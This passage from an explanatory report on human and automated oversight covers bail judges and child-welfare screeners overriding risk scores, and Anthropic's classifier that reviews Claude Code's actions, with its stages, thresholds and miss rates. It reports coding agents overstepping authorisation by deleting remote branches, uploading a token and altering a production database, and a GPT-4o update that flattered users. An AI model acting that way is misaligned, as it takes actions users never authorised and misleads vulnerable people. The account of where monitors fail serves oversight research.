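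Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the analysis with regressions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and reached a similar conclusion. But they found slight automation bias for flagged reports, where overriding the score required a supervisor's approval.

### What the screeners knew

Screeners had information that was missing from the faulty score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

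It probably helped that the screeners gathered information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, as *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, the radiologists who were misled by wrong ratings saw the rating alongside the image.

Screeners who start work after an agency adopts such a tool may not do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without one. This could mean that their independent judgement is weaker, though new workers may also have good reason to trust their own judgement less.

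### The dispute over racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. In their first analysis, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children under this rule, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. The table shows the results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

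| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, flagged children only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The rule in the third row would investigate 58% of all children, compared with about 47% for the workers, so a lower threshold could explain part of its larger gap. But the rule in the last row, which investigates only flagged children, would cover about 26% of all children and still leave a gap of 11.7 points. If the tool had investigated at the same rate as the workers, its gap would therefore probably have been at least 12 points, well above the workers' gap.

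Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call this comparison "purely theoretical" because nobody designed the tool to work without people. Two of the three helped to build the tool. The three researchers compared screening before and after its introduction and found that it reduced the racial gap by 19%, and by 46% among children with the same score.

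That before-and-after result is disputed. Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool neither widened nor narrowed disparities, and the first two rows of the table barely differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues used data from a much longer period, 2010 to 2020, which may explain some of the disagreement. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) also reports smaller racial differences, but attributes them to the combination of the tool and the policy changes around it.

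A smaller racial gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily better for children. If reported Black children are in more danger on average, equal rates could leave some of them unprotected. But if past discrimination filled the records with unnecessary contacts, a tool that relies on those records will send investigators to families who don't need them.

The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the tool handled badly. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

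Workers were also trying to achieve something different from what the tool predicts, which makes it hard to say who was more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues compared grading workers on the tool's targets to scoring a player in a game they aren't playing. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not settle the question.

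### A randomised trial in Colorado

A trial in a Colorado county provides better evidence on whether such scores protect children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned which families would have a similar score available to the team of about five social workers discussing their case. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The score summarised past records and again left out the current allegation.

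Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose score was available. The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose them better. They didn't simply pick the highest scores. Their notes suggest that a summary of a family's past freed them to discuss what had changed at home. On a combined index of harm, which also included outcomes such as avoidable emergency visits, the improvement only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

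The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't. It didn't test the algorithm deciding alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score would have done better than the algorithm alone, but this estimate depends on modelling what would have happened to families under decisions that nobody made.

### Measuring a judge's overrides

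Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, judges there must consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for new arrests. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

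Counting overrides that turned out badly would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so see more misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared them with the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest:

Δ = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share with the lowest scores

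A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers a different threshold has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. In signal detection terms, Δ measures how well the judge tells defendants apart, separately from how strict the judge is.

The second rate in the formula is hard to estimate because some defendants with low scores were in jail and had no chance to misbehave. If judges had picked out the safest defendants to release, looking only at similar people whom they released would make the algorithm look better than it is.

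The researchers solved this with the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift, so each judge's defendants were similar on average. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. They repeated the method for defendants below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's results at every release rate.

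### Nine judges in ten

The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The second figure implies that the defendants whom judges detained were safer, on average, than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which is about 13.2 of every 100 defendants. If releasing everyone would have raised that to 14.7, the 17 detained would have added only 1.5, a misconduct rate of about 9%.

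The margin of error is wide, though. The uncertainty in the 14.7% alone means the rate among the detained could be as high as about 20%, which would make the judges' choices better than random. The share of judges who did worse than random has a 95% range of about 42% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more certain, and it held for missed court dates alone and for new arrests alone.

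### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as "high-skill" if they had more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm. This threshold is low, so the group probably includes some judges who did not beat it. High-skill judges were similar to the others in experience and politics, and overrode the algorithm about as often. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

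The researchers then trained one model to imitate the better judges and another to imitate the weaker ones, using only information that the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups came from how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a strong predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted when an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances,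 and less to race.

With about 600 cases per judge, the estimates are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the better judges and let only them override the algorithm. The court could instead add the useful information to the algorithm, or tell judges what happened to the people they released.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

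### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for an override in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. Overriding the formula is justified because a broken leg is decisive and too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula.

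Meehl nevertheless favoured formulas. A later preface to his book, summarised in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the expert. One reason is that people think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overruling the formula, when they have not.

Suppose the formula predicts that each of 1,000 professors will go to the cinema. Ten have broken a leg and stay at home, while 90% of the others go. An observer who overrides the formula for those ten corrects ten errors. If he also overrides it for 50 professors who merely look tired, he corrects five more errors but creates 45, so he does worse than the formula alone. He could make up to 12 exceptions for tiredness, along with the ten for broken legs, and still make fewer errors than the formula. This is the base-rate problem from the first section,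 with the reviewer's exceptions in place of the software's alerts.

The same idea applies when a person adjusts a probability. Let v be the correction that the person's extra information justifies, which averages zero over many cases. Let b be the person's constant bias and e the random noise in their judgement, unrelated to v. Ignoring the extra information leaves an average squared error of Var(v), where Var is the variance. Using it as this person does leaves b² + Var(e). The person therefore improves on the score only if

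Var(v) > b² + Var(e)

Suppose a judge has no constant bias, the judge's extra information typically justifies changing the score by 5 percentage points, and mood and recent events typically add an error of 8 points. Replacing the score with the judge's estimate then reduces accuracy, because the squared error rises from 25 to 64. Moving only a quarter of the way from the score to the judge's estimate gives a squared error of about 18, lower than either alone. An agency could therefore treat a noisy reviewer's view as one more input to the decision instead of letting the reviewer overrule the score.

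This helps to explain the contrast between Allegheny County and the bail court. In Allegheny County, the fault left out history that was plainly visible in the records, so the justified corrections were unusually large and easy to find. The bail judges generally made their decisions from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Most of what they knew beyond the score came from the same report, and much of that information had little predictive value.

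The two studies also used different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff overruled wrong scores more often than right ones. Angelova and colleagues asked whether a judge's overrides improved results overall. A screener who overruled most of the wrong scores but also many right ones could pass the first test and fail the second.

### When people and AI do better together

The bail judges' results are closer to what experiments usually find. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07),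 but better than people alone (g = 0.64).

Combining human and AI judgment improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's answers to reject.

Comparing staff and AI together with whichever does better alone is a demanding test. An agency often doesn't know in advance which will do better, and picking the winner after the results are in slightly overstates how good it is, because luck may have helped it. The combination can also do worse than the AI alone and still be much better than the agency's current staff working alone.

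The pattern also holds for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

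Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding is consistent with the Colorado trial, where the score summarised a family's past and the social workers concentrated on the new allegation.

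## Approving the actions of coding agents

A programmer who uses an AI coding agent may have to approve or reject dozens or hundreds of its actions a day. When the AI company Anthropic tested people on this task, participants stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while an automated classifier stopped about eight in nine.

### From prompts to a classifier

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer as well as write code. Suppose a programmer asks one to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel copies of a project's code). The agent lists the branches, picks those that look old and proposes a command to delete them. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, pauses at this point, shows the programmer the command and runs it only if the programmer approves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks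 for approval in this mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

These prompts exist because agents sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live service's production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that were trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

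Approval prompts prevent people from starting a long task and walking away, so some users turned off all the checks. In March 2026 Anthropic offered an alternative called auto mode, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as a "middle path". In this mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and reviews potentially harmful actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The user moves from approving individual actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

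Auto mode was optional at first, but Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions launched by other programs still started in Manual.

### What users did with the prompts

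Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many were clicking without reading. The rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and careful readers would approve those too. Similarly, the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with their risk scores doesn't by itself show that they accepted the scores without scrutiny.

Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. About 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. For people who work without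 prompts, auto mode adds a check.

Independent research also suggests that many people review permission requests lightly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably underreport this.

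Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions much more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions. This is a bad sign for rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, that rely partly on making reviewers aware of a risk.

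### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the goal and the approach, and the user knows best what they wanted. A command may reveal very little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of damaged files, gives the example of a prompt to run `setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw one-line command, which gives users less information than a plan or a preview of the changes.

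The 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger, though, because someone may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer a simpler design. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly interrupted agents for such reasons. About 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

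Plans can also leave out the dangerous detail. "Delete branches that nobody has used for a year" is a reasonable plan, but the command that carries it out might also delete a colleague's unfinished work. Reviewing the plan catches misunderstandings about the goal, but a person or a program still has to check the commands.

Showing the effects of an action may make that second check easier. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. But those who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four risky types of action this way, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People who inspect diffs may instead be more careful in general.

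### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

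The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals, but some of the decline may have occurred because testers who got through 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start.

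Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or they may have read the command without understanding it. Fewer prompts might help people who approve without reading, but people who don't understand the command need a better description of it.

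Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better performance in a different setting. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The clear descriptions, the short session and the high base rate of overreach may all have helped. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly welcome. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

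Reducing the number of prompts did not improve oversight in this study. A second group saw only ten prompts because an automated check had already allowed the other eight actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance and did about 20 percentage points worse than the first. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked.

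### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
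| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier also stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. With the classifier in place, people would have to review the prompts in about 175 sessions to stop one more dangerous command, even if every session contained a dangerous command.

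If the person could overrule the classifier, a command would be stopped only when both objected, which happened 137 times, or 13%. This is the same problem as the fraud clerk who dismisses real alerts, but much worse. A warning from the classifier would probably make people more suspicious, so they might not approve all 800 of those commands, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Two stages and their thresholds

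The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

An action is blocked only if both stages object. As with the two-person check on facial recognition matches, this reduces false alarms and increases misses. Anthropic published these results when it launched auto mode:

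| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The value of the second stage depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about 93 of them and block nearly 8,500 harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier would stop 83 and block about 400 harmless ones. The second stage therefore prevents about 8,100 false alarms but lets through about ten more dangerous actions. At this rate, it is worth having unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

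A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent just tries another approach. Leaking a company's passwords could easily be more than 780 times as bad, while deleting a scratch file would not be. A single threshold can't suit both, as with the $20 and $1,000 card payments in the first section. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for some of the worst cases. For example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

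False alarms also matter because they can end automatic approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if there is no user to ask. False alarms would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions on average with only the first stage, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

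Testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since led Anthropic to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A fix like this reaches every user at once, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of reviewers, but a new flaw would also reach every user.

### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, and they knew less than an owner would about which files mattered. Real users might do better, although the settings described above suggest that many wouldn't review the commands at all.

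One planted command per session can measure misses but not false alarms, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100% while blocking all the work. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from a separate test on the actions of Anthropic's own employees, so nobody has compared people and the classifier on both kinds of error in the same sessions. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than real overeager actions, 17% of which it missed.

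Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it can work longer without interruption. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's website, says Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the study's results wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws to explain. But the size of the gap for ordinary users remains uncertain.

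Data from real use is weaker evidence. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and users chose their own mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions because the work is more dangerous.

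The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds the main conclusion convincing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Independent tests with unclear instructions

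Two independent studies tested the classifier on tasks where the limits of the user's request were unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built 128 such tasks for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* to test newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and the classifier approves.

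| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous planted commands (Anthropic) | 11% | Not measured |
| Real overeager actions and ordinary traffic (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Unclear requests, April (Ji and colleagues) | 70% | 32% |
| Unclear requests, November (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
| The November actions, with the limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% | 2% |

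The checkers did very poorly on unclear requests. In November, Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of 24 actions that went too far and 37% of 52 permitted ones, a difference that could be chance in samples this small. It missed 54% of the actions that went too far, compared with 80% for Qwen Code's checker and 93% for OpenAI's Codex. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, which are much rarer in ordinary work.

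A more capable classifier wouldn't necessarily solve this. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A stranger reviewing the same command would also have had to guess. Only the user knows whose files the agent may delete, just as the doctor in the first section knew that the patient refused transfusions.

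Users can supply that knowledge before the agent starts. Yang and colleagues added a statement of the limits to each request, for example, that the agent may delete only files belonging to one named person. When the classifier reviewed the same actions again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer twice.) When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action that broke them. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

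The researchers took these statements from the answer key, so they were always complete. Real users will forget some limits and not think of others. Even so, writing one sentence at the start is much less work than reading 50 commands, and it uses knowledge that the classifier doesn't have.

### What to leave to the user

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March, it wrote that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression". People missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but an engineer who switches to manual approval for ten changes to a system she runs has more knowledge, more at stake and fewer prompts than the testers had. Nobody has measured how well such an engineer does, and the testers' 17% early in a session is a reason not to rely on her alone.

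Experienced users already seem to divide the work in a similar way. They approve more actions automatically than newer users do, but also interrupt the agent more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Interrupting lets people act on errors they are good at noticing, such as the agent misunderstanding the task. It works less well for a single command that deletes a database, because the damage may be complete before anyone reacts.

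For those commands, users can set limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands in their settings, and that an engineering manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Willison would go further and run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access this way takes more work to set up and rules out some useful tasks, but an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if the classifier and the user both approve the command.

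## The flattering GPT-4o update and the testers who noticed something wrong

In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier caught dangerous commands that people had approved. At OpenAI in April 2025, by contrast, some expert testers thought a new version of ChatGPT felt "slightly off", but the company released it because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

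### The checks before release

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked new versions. OpenAI ran them on fixed sets of questions to measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests mainly covered harm a malicious user could cause, but also sensitive subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked at length to each version, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of users on the old one.

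Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. The few that scored best for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests, where a version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, that it was too eager to keep conversations going, and that its praise was excessive.

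Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can't do much with a feeling that something is off, but they could have ordered a test for sycophancy if someone had named it, since it was already against OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.

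OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results. It chose the results, and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

### How training came to reward flattery

In the last stage of training, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

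Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores 7.7 and the flattering one 6.3. If it counts for only 60%, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2. The change in weighting alone makes training push the model towards flattery.

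Thumbs-up data is especially likely to favour flattery because the person who asked the question also judges the answer. A person comparing two reviews of a stranger's business plan has no particular reason to prefer the more flattering one. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks that having the same person ask and judge probably produces sycophancy.

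### Why the automated checks missed it

None of the tests that OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Good scores in mathematics and coding were no evidence either way, because a model can solve equations correctly and still flatter users. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

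The safety tests mostly checked whether someone with bad intentions could get dangerous help, but HH could harm people who had no bad intentions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI had some tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

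The A/B test failed for a different reason. It measured users' approval, which training had just rewarded the model for winning, so HH was likely to do well whether or not it was a better assistant. Testing it on ten times as many people would have measured its popularity more precisely without revealing the problem. People also rate one answer at a time, but constant agreement may cause harm over weeks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

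An A/B test also compares a new version only with the previous one, which in this case was already too flattering. After the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If each version is slightly more flattering than the one before and users like it slightly better, every test will make the new version look like an improvement.

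Lambert finds the decision to release understandable. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and he writes that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky". Testers can talk themselves into thinking that a model is good or bad. But under the cost rule from the first section, even a fairly small chance that the testers were right was a good reason for OpenAI to wait and investigate. Waiting would have delayed an update, while releasing a bad version exposed a large share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to it.

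### The rollback and the promise to block launches

Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

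OpenAI restored a version from late March, named GG, which was one of those that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the worst of the flattery.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.

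This would have given the testers' concerns about HH more weight, but OpenAI didn't specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification of them. OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

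### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic has had similar trouble detecting faults much less subtle than flattery. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes kept Claude from considering the most probable next word. Users began complaining in early August, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, their complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company didn't open an investigation until late August.

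Bugs like these can seriously affect individual users while hardly changing an average score. At first, the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose the model normally gets 80% of an evaluation's 1,000 questions right, and the bug halves its success on the questions it affects. The score would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3. But the routing was "sticky", so users sent to the wrong server tended to return there for follow-up messages. They got repeated bad answers and had good reason to complain.

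Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so evaluations can miss them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 29 August a routine change sent far more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4's traffic in the worst hour, and engineers didn't immediately connect the new complaints with that change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve the public.

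Users were ahead of the evaluations again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes:

| Change | What Anthropic's checks found beforehand |
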